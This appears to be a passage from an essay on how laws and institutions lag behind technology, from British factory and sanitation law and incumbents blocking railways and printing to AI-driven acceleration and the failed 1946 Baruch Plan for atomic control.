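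Allen's explanation for the sixty-year pause in wage growth doesn't require laws or other institutions to have lagged behind technology. New machines raised the return on capital, and the share of national income going to profits rose from about 20 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of these profits. Once the country had enough capital to use the new technology fully, wages began to rise with output. Other economic historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Of these, only the Corn Laws are an institution, and Allen suspects they were incidental because his model produces a similar pause without them.

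The economic historian Gregory Clark disputes Allen's figures. He thinks that wages grew faster and output more slowly, so that workers gained the most. He estimates that output per person rose by 29 per cent between 1760 and 1860, while Nicholas Crafts estimates 73 per cent. Part of the gap comes from a disagreement over how many people evaded income tax around 1801, because more evasion would mean that Britain was already richer then and grew more slowly afterwards. Allen replies that Clark inferred property incomes from the rents on new lettings, which exceeded average rents at a time of inflation. Three estimates made at the time put national income at £204 million to £243 million, and the older figure of £232 million falls within that range. Clark's wage series also shows a pause, though a milder one. Allen's argument is stronger, but the wage figures are weak evidence about institutions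 in either case.

The law on factory children is a clearer case of lag. Water-powered cotton mills were employing children in the 1780s. Parliament passed an Act to protect apprentices in 1802 and barred children under nine from cotton mills in 1819, but it did not create a paid inspectorate until the Factory Act of 1833. The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* records that the Act also banned night work for children and limited those aged 9 to 13 to nine hours a day. Their weekly limit was 48 hours.

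Parliament passed the 1833 Factory Act before it had enough inspectors, birth records or schools to carry it out. There were four inspectors for about 4,000 mills, and owners widely evaded the Act, according to UK Parliament. An inspector who visited one mill every working day would have needed more than three years to see his share of roughly a thousand. He also had no easy way to check a child's age, because civil registration of births did not begin until 1837, so the law relied on certificates from surgeons who judged by a child's appearance. The Act's text, reprinted in *1833 factories act*, includes a punishment for forging these certificates. The Act also required factory children to attend school and had to provide for more schools.

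Town sanitation was similarly delayed, but for different reasons. By 1851 more than half the population of England and Wales lived in towns, many of which had few proper sewers. Cholera, which spreads through water contaminated with sewage, first reached Britain in 1831. The civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report on the filth of the towns in 1842, but Parliament did not pass a Public Health Act until 1848.

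The 1848 Act mostly allowed towns to act rather than requiring them to. A town could set up a local board of health if a tenth of its ratepayers (the people who paid local property taxes) petitioned for one. The central authorities could impose a board only where more than 23 people in every thousand died each year. Sewers were expensive, and the cost fell on ratepayers, who also elected the councils and boards that decided whether to build them. A landlord with ten cottages would pay more in rates, and perhaps also for connecting the cottages to the sewer, while the main benefit went to his tenants' children. Outside the chartered boroughs, owners of valuable property had several votes each. In many towns, candidates who promised to keep the rates down did well, and construction was delayed. A second major Act in 1866 gave central government more power to compel towns, and the Public Health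 Act of 1875 made drainage a clear duty of local authorities throughout England and Wales.

| | Factory children | Town sewage |
|---|---|---|
| Harm widespread | 1780s | by the early 1830s |
| First national law | 1802 | 1848 |
| First law with inspectors, or with a clear duty to act | 1833 | 1875 |
| Approximate lag | 50 years | 45 years |

The lags are about the same length, but the delays came at different stages. Parliament legislated fairly early for factory children, then took three decades to provide even four inspectors. It took 17 years to pass a law on sewage, and another 27 to require what that law had only permitted. Factory law looks slow rather than stuck, since successive Acts improved it through ordinary procedure. Sanitation was closer to stuck in towns where the people who would have to pay for the sewers could outvote the rest, and those towns acted only under outside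 pressure.

The number of deaths caused by the delay is uncertain. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in the large provincial towns fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, when the national average was about 41. By their estimates, it did not return to 34 until the 1850s. In *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends*, Romola Davenport reports finding no such dramatic drop, even with their method. More young children did die in this period, but she argues that scarlet fever, which was also a major cause of death in the countryside, could explain the increase.

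Sewers would have done little against scarlet fever. So if Davenport is right, the 1830s are a poor date for the start of the harm, and part of the rise in deaths would have happened no matter how quickly the towns built drains. But everyone in this dispute agrees that the large towns were unhealthy. Cholera and typhoid killed people there throughout the period, and clean water and drains would have saved many of them.

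### Objections to the idea of lag

Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* explains that most scholars of technology now think societies shape their technologies and are not merely acted upon by them. These scholars reject the picture suggested by the word "lag", in which technology changes first and by itself, and law follows. Electrification supports their view, because factories got cheap power partly as a result of an earlier change in who regulated the power companies.

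Ogburn acknowledged that his account was not a universal rule and that people might sometimes prepare an adjustment in advance. One of his examples involves no new machine. The Hopi of Arizona lived on top of steep mesas several hundred feet high, probably for defence, and women carried water up every day. Raids had stopped in the 1860s, but in 1922 the Hopi were only beginning to move down. The useful part of his idea is that conditions can change before the rules do, and the cause of the change matters little.

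A more serious complaint is that measuring a lag requires an opinion about what people should have done. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a history of the concept, reports that critics called the concept subjective and that it appealed to social scientists who wanted to seem impartial while taking sides. The dates in the table above are open to the same complaint. A mill owner in 1820 might have said that no law was late, because none was needed. Stating which harm each lag is measured from helps, because readers can then choose a different starting date. The gap between a law's passage and its enforcement is easier to defend as a lag, because Parliament had already decided what should be done.

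Delay is not always a fault, because hasty reform can also do harm. Ogburn warned that many proposed reforms would not be improvements, and that an old rule will always seem to lag once somebody thinks of a better one. London's first efforts at sanitary reform show why reformers need to understand the cause of a problem. Chadwick believed that disease came from bad smells. In the late 1840s he and his fellow commissioners had London's sewers flushed into the Thames to get rid of the stench, although several companies took drinking water from the river. Cholera returned in 1848 and killed about 14,000 Londoners, and the flushing may well have added to the death toll. A few years later, the physician John Snow produced strong evidence that cholera spread through water. This doesn't excuse the ratepayers, who objected to the cost of reform.

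A rule written when people know little about a technology may also remain in force after they have learned more. Parliament passed its first Electric Lighting Act in 1882, the year of Edison's first power stations. It feared private monopolies like those in gas and water, so it gave local authorities the right to buy out an electricity company after 21 years, on terms that left investors little for the business they had built up. Parliament extended the period to 42 years in 1888. But in the 1882 Act it had also treated electricity as a service for a single town or district, and the cheapest supply later came from large stations serving whole regions. Britain ended up with hundreds of small undertakings, many of them incompatible, and did not begin to build a national grid until after another Act in 1926.

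## How incumbents block adaptation

The British ratepayers who voted against sewers understood the proposal but did not want to pay for it. Several nineteenth-century monarchs obstructed railways and factories, even though they could have taxed the extra output. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) argue that these rulers feared losing power. Factories bring workers together in cities and make new people rich, and either group may want a different government. Acemoglu and Robinson use the term *political replacement effect* for a ruler's reluctance to allow a beneficial change because it makes his removal more likely.

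### The ruler's choice

Acemoglu and Robinson's model has a ruler, his citizens and a supply of possible successors. The ruler first decides whether to allow a change that would raise output at no cost, such as a new machine or courts that enforce contracts. Everyone then learns how much disruption removing him would cause, which depends partly on luck, and the citizens decide whether to replace him. A successor always allows the change, because he can't be removed until the next round. Whoever is in power at the end of the round collects taxes, and a ruler who has lost power gets nothing from then on.

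A ruler who allows the change and survives can tax a larger output. But the change also unsettles the arrangements that protected him, which on average makes him easier to remove. Blocking it preserves that protection but gives citizens a new reason to remove him, since any successor would adopt it. He will block the change only if doing so makes him safer overall, by enough to outweigh the lost income.

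Suppose a ruler's rents (the income he gets from holding power) are 100 without the change and 120 with it. His expected income from each choice is the rents multiplied by his chance of staying in power.

| Ruler | Chance of survival if he blocks | Chance of survival if he adopts | Expected rents if he blocks | Expected rents if he adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly entrenched | 0.95 | 0.7 | 95 | 84 |
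| Safe either way | 0.95 | 0.95 | 95 | 114 |
| Facing strong rivals | 0.6 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |

Rulers are most likely to block change when they are partly entrenched, meaning strong enough to survive as things are but might not survive the change. A secure ruler can collect the extra income from the change without fear of losing power, and one with strong rivals has to deliver the change before a rival does.

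In the model, a ruler's chance of survival depends on his advantage over a challenger if he adopts the change (*m*), the factor by which blocking multiplies that advantage (*g*), and the proportion by which the change raises output (*r*). He survives with probability 0.5 + *m* if he adopts and 0.5 + *gm* − *r* if he blocks, with anything above 1 treated as certainty. The partly entrenched ruler in the table has *m* = 0.2, *g* = 3.25 and *r* = 0.2. With the same *g* and *r*, he would block only if *m* were between about 0.15 and 0.33. He would also adopt if the change were valuable enough. If it raised output by 30 per cent instead of 20, he could expect 91 from adopting and 85 from blocking.

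The citizens could afford to pay this ruler to accept the original change. Adopting it would lower his expected rents by 11 and leave him with a 0.3 chance of losing power. A pension of 40 if he loses power would make up for this, since its expected value is 12 (0.3 × 40). If his rents are a fifth of output, the change raises output by 100, which is more than enough to fund the pension. But once he is out of power he can't make anyone pay it, and his successor would rather keep the money. He can foresee this, so the promise is worth nothing to him. Buying out an opponent requires someone who can enforce the deal on both sides, and a country usually has nobody above its ruler to do that.

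Acemoglu and Robinson add two factors to the model that matter for their historical cases. First, some rulers have income that doesn't grow with technology, such as feudal dues from land, and they lose it if they lose office. Suppose the ruler who would adopt for a 30 per cent gain also collects 100 in land rents. Blocking is now worth 170 to him (0.85 × 200) and adopting only 161 (0.7 × 230), so he blocks. Second, a foreign threat encourages adoption, because a backward country is easier to conquer. Suppose the partly entrenched ruler in the table has a 0.8 chance of escaping invasion if he blocks and 0.96 if he adopts. His expected rents fall from 95 to 76 if he blocks but only from 84 to about 81 if he adopts, so he adopts.

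### Railways and revolution

Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855 and came to the throne during an attempted coup, allowed very few railways for a country of that size. A short line from St Petersburg to the palace at Tsarskoye Selo opened in 1837, and the line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas ordered, opened in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson slightly undercount when they write that Russia built only one railway in his reign. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, turned down proposals because, he said, railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel". Historians whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote say the government expected that factories would concentrate revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would help them move about.

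Russia lost the Crimean War of 1853 to 1856 to a coalition that included Britain and France. Nicholas's son, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale, set up Western-style courts and freed the serfs. Nicholas had had some reason to worry, because unrest grew quickly along with industry. A wave of strikes in 1902 and 1903 preceded the revolution of 1905.

In the Habsburg Empire, Emperor Francis I refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". The first such line came only after his death in 1835. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, his successors largely continued his policy until the revolution of 1848, after which the state finished emancipating the peasants and began to promote industry.

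British landowners had less to fear. They controlled Parliament for most of the century, had a secure base in the House of Lords, and conceded power gradually through the Reform Acts of 1832, 1867 and 1884. Many also had money in trade. In Prussia, the landowning nobles, or Junkers, at first opposed factories in the east and distrusted railways. After 1848 they allied with industrialists, and the German constitution of 1871 gave Prussia enough votes in the upper house to block laws its elite disliked. By then they could allow industry to grow without losing control. At the other extreme, in the United States, 56 per cent of adult white men voted in the presidential election of 1828, and a politician who obstructed growth risked losing his seat.

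These cases fit the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson had no separate measure of how secure each elite was, and they classified the countries knowing which had industrialised. They count British landowners as entrenched, although they had to give up power in stages, and Ottoman sultans as insecure, although other scholars have blamed Ottoman stagnation on an elite that was too secure. They have evidence for both judgements. For example, Sultan Selim III began to reform his army and finances in the 1790s, and his opponents deposed him in 1807. Still, a model in which both very weak and very strong rulers adopt is easy to fit to cases like these.

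The change in Russia after the Crimean War is better evidence because it happened within one country and one dynasty. But Nicholas died during the war, so it is hard to separate the effect of the defeat from that of a new tsar. The Japanese case helps separate the two. Japan's military government, the shogunate, had almost prohibited overseas trade before American warships arrived in 1853. Civil war followed in the 1860s, but according to a historian whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, the country would probably have modernised whichever side won. This suggests that the foreign threat mattered more than who was in charge.

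But an outside threat may lead a ruler to attempt reform without making him strong enough to get others to accept it. Selim also wanted a stronger army because he feared foreign enemies, and his reforms turned the established groups against him.

### Lost power or lost income

An older view is that groups that profit from an old technology use their influence to keep out a new one that would reduce their income, and that a society advances only when it can defeat them. Acemoglu and Robinson trace this idea through the work of the economists Mancur Olson, Joel Mokyr, Per Krusell and José-Víctor Ríos-Rull, and Stephen Parente and Edward Prescott.

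Acemoglu and Robinson object that a group powerful enough to stop a change could instead allow it and use that power to take a share of the gains. The group would need to resist only if the change also threatened its power. They point out that British landowners accepted industrialisation even though it hurt land values.

This objection applies to people who can tax the whole economy, but most incumbents have much narrower power. The owner of a river boat may have a friend in the ministry who will refuse a railway its permit, but that friend can't give him a tenth of the railway's profits for the next thirty years. If the railway opens, the boat owner loses his business. So the two theories may both be right about different people.

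Comin and Hobijn (2006), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested whether such lobbying affected the spread of 20 technologies through 23 industrial countries over two centuries. There is no complete record of favours and bribes, so they inferred lobbying from its effects. They assumed that obstruction is worthwhile only when the new technology is not overwhelmingly better than the old one. The telegraph cut the time needed to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, too large an improvement for regulation to protect the couriers. By their estimates, the telephone improved on the telegraph by a factor of less than three, so hostile rules might keep telegraph companies in business for years. If lobbying matters, a government that is easy to lobby should therefore delay telephones more than telegraphs.

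Comin and Hobijn judged how easy each government was to lobby from four traits. Democracy and effective courts make selling favours riskier for politicians, while military rule and a legislature that answers to no higher authority make it easier. All four traits had a bigger effect on the spread of technologies with a close predecessor, in the direction the theory predicts. The results were very similar when they looked only at predecessors that required large fixed investments, where a few big producers would have had the money to lobby.

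This design is clever because it deals with the objection that well-governed countries adopt everything faster, since good government in general should speed up the telegraph as well as the telephone. But the researchers had to judge which technologies had close predecessors, and they admit that their estimates are noisy. Their measure of the courts also comes from 1980 to 1983, although the technology data go back two hundred years. The results are good evidence that barriers slow some technologies, but only indirect evidence of who put them there.

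One of Comin and Hobijn's historical examples bears on the dispute with Acemoglu and Robinson. China, Spain and Portugal all had undemocratic governments for at least much of the second half of the nineteenth century. By the end of the century, China had 829 kilometres of railway. Portugal had almost three times as much and Spain 13 times as much, although China is about 19 times the size of Spain. Comin and Hobijn argue that this was because China already moved goods by river and canal. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping rice paid as tax, had good reason to obstruct railways. Spain and Portugal had no comparable water transport, and Spanish railway builders received tax breaks and could import goods duty-free.

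If autocrats obstructed railways mainly because they feared revolution, we would expect more obstruction in Spain and Portugal. The example therefore favours the view that lost income is what matters, but only slightly, because China was also far poorer and its officials had reason to worry about the foreigners who wanted to build many of the lines.

### The Ottoman printing press

Many histories say that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 on pain of death, and that his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. The first officially approved press for books in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, opened in Istanbul in the 1720s, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg's. If the story is true, it is one of the longest recorded cases of blocking a new technology.

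Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, try to explain why the Ottomans resisted printing when they had adopted guns within decades. A sultan's revenue depended on how much his subjects produced and what share he could collect. He could collect a larger share if they believed he had a right to rule, and religious scholars encouraged this belief. The scholars' authority came from passing on knowledge in person, and cheap books would have weakened it.

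Suppose the empire produces 1,000 and the sultan collects 20 per cent, or 200. Printing raises output to 1,050 but reduces his share to 18 per cent, so he collects 189. Guns also raise output to 1,050, through conquest, but they make taxes easier to collect and increase his share to 22 per cent, or 231. He therefore adopts guns and restricts printing, because guns increase his revenue and printing reduces it.

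According to Coşgel and colleagues, European rulers had less reason to restrict printing because by 1450 they no longer depended so heavily on the Church for their legitimacy. By the eighteenth century, the sultans had also begun to depend less on religious scholars. Corruption and family privilege had damaged the scholars' reputation, and local notables had become more important in raising taxes, so the sultans had less to lose by allowing a press.

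Coşgel and colleagues themselves doubt that the edicts of 1485 and 1515 existed, since nobody has found a copy. Blair (2023) recounts that the historian Kathryn Schwartz, in a 2017 article, traced the story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable writer who offered no evidence for it. Various authors mention four bans, but Schwartz found decrees for only two, and neither was a ban. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect European merchants who were importing books in Arabic, and in 1727 Ahmed III gave İbrahim Müteferrika permission to print. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz also objects to asking why the Ottomans took so long, arguing that the question treats Europe's experience of printing as the standard for everyone else.

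There may still have been some restriction. The blogger Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, quotes a sixteenth-century traveller, Nicolas de Nicolay, who reported that Jewish printers in the empire worked in several languages but were not allowed to print Turkish or Arabic. The 1727 decree also contains a promise that printing "will not again be hidden", which sounds like the end of a prohibition. Pearse concludes that there was a ban in practice, whatever its legal form.

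That conclusion is too strong if few people wanted printed books. Istanbul's approved presses published only 33 books in the rest of the eighteenth century, and Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real start of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the empire to the nineteenth. Readers also had an alternative. Nir Shafir's *The Order and Disorder of Communication* (2024) reports that cheap hand-copied pamphlets were already circulating in the seventeenth century. However, the licence excluded works on religious law and theology, which may have been what most buyers wanted, so the low output doesn't prove that demand was low.

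The Italian soldier and scholar Luigi Marsigli, who knew the empire well in the late seventeenth century, denied that printing was banned. He wrote that the Turks avoided printing to protect the income of copyists, who numbered 90,000 in Constantinople alone. The figure is hard to believe, but his explanation is an early version of the theory that people block a technology to protect their income. However, *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that religious scholars and calligraphers did much of the work at the later Ottoman presses. Senior judges even revived Müteferrika's press after his death. This is some evidence against both theories, although groups that worked at the presses once the state wanted them might still have opposed printing two centuries earlier.

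*Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes Arabic-script tax receipts that were block-printed in the 1690s. Either the government or forgers may have printed them. If the government did, it was using printing where it helped to raise revenue, much as Coşgel and colleagues would expect.

The famous Ottoman edicts against printing probably never existed, though there was probably some restriction on printing in Arabic script, at least for non-Muslims. Historians don't know how much difference that restriction made. Ottoman printing is therefore a poor case for choosing between theories of blocking, although writers often use it as a leading example.

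### The tools of blocking

A ruler can forbid a technology, as Francis I of Austria did with the steam railway, but a ban is conspicuous and others can challenge it. A licence is more flexible because the ruler can set its terms. The Ottoman permission of 1727 named the printers, listed the subjects they could publish and appointed four religious scholars to oversee the proofreading. In China, officials refused railway companies permits for the best routes or made them use Chinese parts, which the country could barely produce.

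Officials who regulate an industry may also come to serve its established firms, which economists call *regulatory capture*. Comin and Hobijn describe how this happened in Japan in the 1930s. A law allowed the government to restrict output in "major industries", and the older cotton spinners asked to be included. From 1935 the rules made firms leave newly installed spindles idle for more of the time than old ones, so a firm that bought better machines could use them less. In cement, a few companies with modern plants left the producers' cartel so that they could expand. The cartel appealed to the government, which in 1934 forced the companies to obey the cartel's limits.

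Japanese telephone equipment makers relied on foreign partners while they were learning the technology, then lobbied for limits on foreign investment once they had nearly caught up. Japan had about as many telephones per person as France just before the military took control in 1932, but it then fell behind and did not catch up again until 1960. The war must explain part of that gap.

Incumbents can keep an arrangement going even after they lose formal power. In *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, Acemoglu and Robinson describe how the planters of the American South did this after the Civil War. Abolition ended their legal hold over workers, but they kept their land, money and ability to organise. They used these, along with violence and laws that kept black citizens from voting, to preserve an economy of large plantations and badly paid labour. Average income in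 the South stayed at about half the national level until the 1940s. If reformers change only the written rules, the old elite may therefore get much the same result by other means.

Often an incumbent only needs to delay a new technology to profit. In Comin and Hobijn's model, the better technology is always adopted eventually, and the old producers pay politicians for one more period of profit. Suppose a canal company earns £1 million a year and will have to close when a railway opens. A three-year public inquiry is worth up to £3 million to the company, even if the company is certain to lose the inquiry. The public may lose far more from the delay, but each passenger loses too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

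### When resistance protects the public

Delay sometimes protects the public. In 1960 the American maker of the sedative thalidomide applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve it without better evidence that it was safe, although the company pressed her repeatedly. By the end of 1961, doctors in other countries had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The same power to withhold approval later kept Omegaven off the market, so its use alone doesn't show whether resistance is justified.

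An incumbent's motives don't show whether its objections are valid. A railway company that calls a rival's buses dangerous wants to protect its fares, but the buses may still have bad brakes. Medical licensing keeps out quacks and also keeps doctors' fees high. A profession that objects to AI may likewise be protecting both the public and its own income.

Two more useful tests are whether a rule holds the old technology to the same standard as the new one, and whether its supporters can say what evidence would change their minds. Kelsey wanted specific evidence of safety, which the company could have supplied if the drug had been safe. The Japanese cotton rule fails the first test because it penalised machines for being new. The Ottoman licence is harder to judge. Appointing proofreaders made sense because a misprint appears in every copy of a book. Excluding theology looks more like a way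 to protect the scholars' authority, although a believer could reply that mistakes matter most in theology.

Ordinary people with little chance of sharing in the gains may also resist. A handloom weaver who opposed the power loom in 1820, during Britain's long pause in wage growth, was right that it would ruin him, and nobody was offering him compensation. But if he had succeeded, he would have protected his own living and left his grandchildren, who worked after wage growth had resumed, worse off.

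## What changes when technology speeds up

American factories took almost four decades to draw half of their mechanical power from electric motors, and children worked in Britain's mills for about five decades before the mills had an inspector. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask how people would cope if technology advanced ten times as fast. They think AI will probably cause such a speed-up by taking over the work of researchers. This would happen in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI doing AI research makes progress much faster.

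### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban Missile Crisis, the thirteen days in 1962 when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision made in 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

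Faster technology causes trouble when people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, including Kennedy's thinking, people would have the same thoughts in the same order and the outcome would be the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with a second version, in which the century takes its usual hundred years but everybody is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day. A minister would still have to deal with every invention as it came along, but would have a tenth of the usual time to read about it, consult anyone or change her mind.

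Many institutions also have fixed timetables. In 2020, a committee of outside advisers to the FDA met to consider Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. If technology changed ten times faster, it would change as much in those 15 days as it now does in five months.

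The same multiplication applies to laws. Suppose a law takes five years to go from first draft to enforcement, so it is based on conditions that are five years out of date. If technology moved ten times as fast, those conditions would be out of date by the equivalent of fifty years at the normal pace, as if Parliament had started drafting a computer law in 1975, when hardly anyone had a computer at home, and passed it unchanged in 2025. To keep the lag to the equivalent of five years, Parliament would have to finish in six months. This calculation exaggerates the problem for laws about things that technology changes slowly, such as housing, because most people would still live in the same houses after five years.

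AI might help officials notice a harm and trace its cause sooner, but most of the delay would remain, as in the earlier example of a fifty-year lag.

The figure of ten is a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run such models grows about 2.5 times. Together, these trends would multiply the amount of research AI can do by 25 each year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would therefore grow many times over each year. Economists disagree about how much of that effort would turn into new technology.

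### Fewer chances to correct a mistake

Parliament needed three factory Acts over 31 years to put paid inspectors in the mills. If mills had spread ten times as fast, the same change would have taken about three years, which might have been enough time for one Act. MacAskill and Moorhouse think institutions usually learn this way, by trial and error over lifetimes, and that an intelligence explosion would leave too little time for it.

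Faster adoption also makes Collingridge's dilemma worse. Suppose engines and refineries had come to depend on the fuel additive in two years instead of twenty, while scientists still needed ten years of health records to show it was harmful. The country would have been committed long before the evidence arrived. Evidence may also come faster for harms that a computer can simulate, but nobody can yet simulate how a town will respond to a new kind of work.

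### A one-year lead

Suppose two countries are improving their technology along the same path, with one a year behind the other. If capability doubles every 20 years, the leader is about 3.5 per cent ahead. If it doubles every two years, the leader is 41 per cent ahead, and if it doubles every six months, the leader is four times as capable. In each case the follower will reach the leader's present level in a year, but when doubling is faster, the leader has a larger advantage to use in the meantime.

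Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of AI that improves AI, suggest that small differences in skill between AI companies could lead to large gaps in their capabilities. They also suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary jump in *de facto* power, which comes from money, force or organisation rather than law, and that elites could use it to capture institutions. Suppose a president acquires surveillance tools a year before anyone else, and the courts need two years to rule on whether he may use them. If he spends that year replacing judges, the ruling may never come. A court that could rule in a month would remove much of the danger. Cunningham and colleagues raise the capture of institutions as a possibility but do not model it, so it is best read as a warning that institutions may respond too slowly.

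### Agreements that have to come early

Two rivals can often agree to share a prize while neither knows who will win it. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and competing for it costs each side 20. A side with probability *p* of winning can expect 100*p* − 20 from competing. At even odds this is 30, so both would rather stop and take 50 each. But once one side thinks its chance is above 0.7, it expects more than 50 from competing and refuses an even split. The two may still agree on an unequal split, say 75 to 25, if the leader trusts the follower to stop competing and the follower trusts the leader to hand over its share. Once one side has won, it has no reason to offer anything.

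Two sides with equal chances can also fail to agree because both are overconfident. If each puts its own chance at 0.75, each expects 55 from competing, and neither will accept half.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work) are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. In the example, faster technology shortens the time during which neither side is confident of winning, but it doesn't make diplomats work any faster.

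### The atomic window, 1945 to 1949

Governments had about four years to agree on international control of atomic energy before a second country had the bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that two senior American science officials warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and the good uranium ore to catch up that soon, and many officials agreed with him.

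The most detailed American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, came from a group of consultants that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They did not think inspecting national plants would be enough, because a reactor that makes electricity can also make material for bombs, and an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. They proposed that an international authority own all the uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself. Anyone else doing that work would then plainly be breaking the rules. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the agreement broke down. An article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency later described the idea as an embryo of world government.

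President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch kept the international authority but weakened its control of mining, and he insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he defended the ban on vetoes by arguing that there would be little time for debate. A country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "To delay may be to die," he said. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed much the same steps in the opposite order.

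| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium supplies | A ban on atomic weapons |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | Their owners destroy them within three months |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |

Each side would have taken most of the risk under the other's plan. The Baruch Plan required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium supplies while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, compared this to asking the Russians to show their only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Most members of the United Nations also sided with the United States, so giving up the veto would have exposed the Soviet Union to punishment by its rivals.

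Under the Gromyko Plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American officials were counting on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe while American troops went home. Neither government offered a serious concession on whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

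On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), reporting from the meeting, called it a historic agreement. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and within weeks it had effectively failed.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets. American officials expected to stay ahead, and Stalin expected to catch up, so both resembled the overconfident rivals in the example above. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build the bomb.

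The Soviet position moved a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but cautions that he may only have wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. Oppenheimer also put much of the blame on the Soviet government, but he thought the Americans should have approached its leaders directly instead of relying on debates at the United Nations.

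Better negotiating by either side therefore probably would not have been enough to secure a deal in 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think a deal would have required a much larger change, such as if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945 and a more accommodating leader had succeeded him. The nuclear arms race was also harder to stop than the switching game because, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each government wanted bombs whether or not the other had them. Without inspection, each had little reason to trust the other's promise to disarm.

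Control became harder still after 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. An inspector who could account for 99 per cent of 10,000 bombs would miss 100, more than five times as many as had existed in 1947. Summerscales (2026) adds in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that by the 1950s uranium had proved too plentiful for anyone to control by owning the mines. The IAEA, founded in 1957, oversees nuclear materials but does not own the industry. Satellites and seismic sensors later let each side watch the other from a distance, which eased the earlier dispute over inspectors. By then, both sides had large arsenals.

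Later agreements and the end of the Cold War brought the number of nuclear warheads down from its peak. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that nine countries had a total of 12,187 warheads in January 2026. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired the following month with no successor. So the arrangement is deeply entrenched, though it hasn't been shown to be permanent.

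If events had moved ten times as fast, the four years between Hiroshima and the Soviet test would have been less than five months. The diplomats took a year just to go from agreeing to set up the commission to voting on its first report.

### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that institutions will have much longer than this to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* they distinguish the invention of a method, its development into a useful product and its diffusion through the economy, and argue that each stage has its own limits on its speed. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it and the slow work of persuading law firms to use the tool. Faster invention doesn't make law firm partners quicker to trust a machine or reorganise their work. In slides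 for a World Bank conference, Narayanan expects the large effects of AI to take decades and compares them with the electrification of factories.

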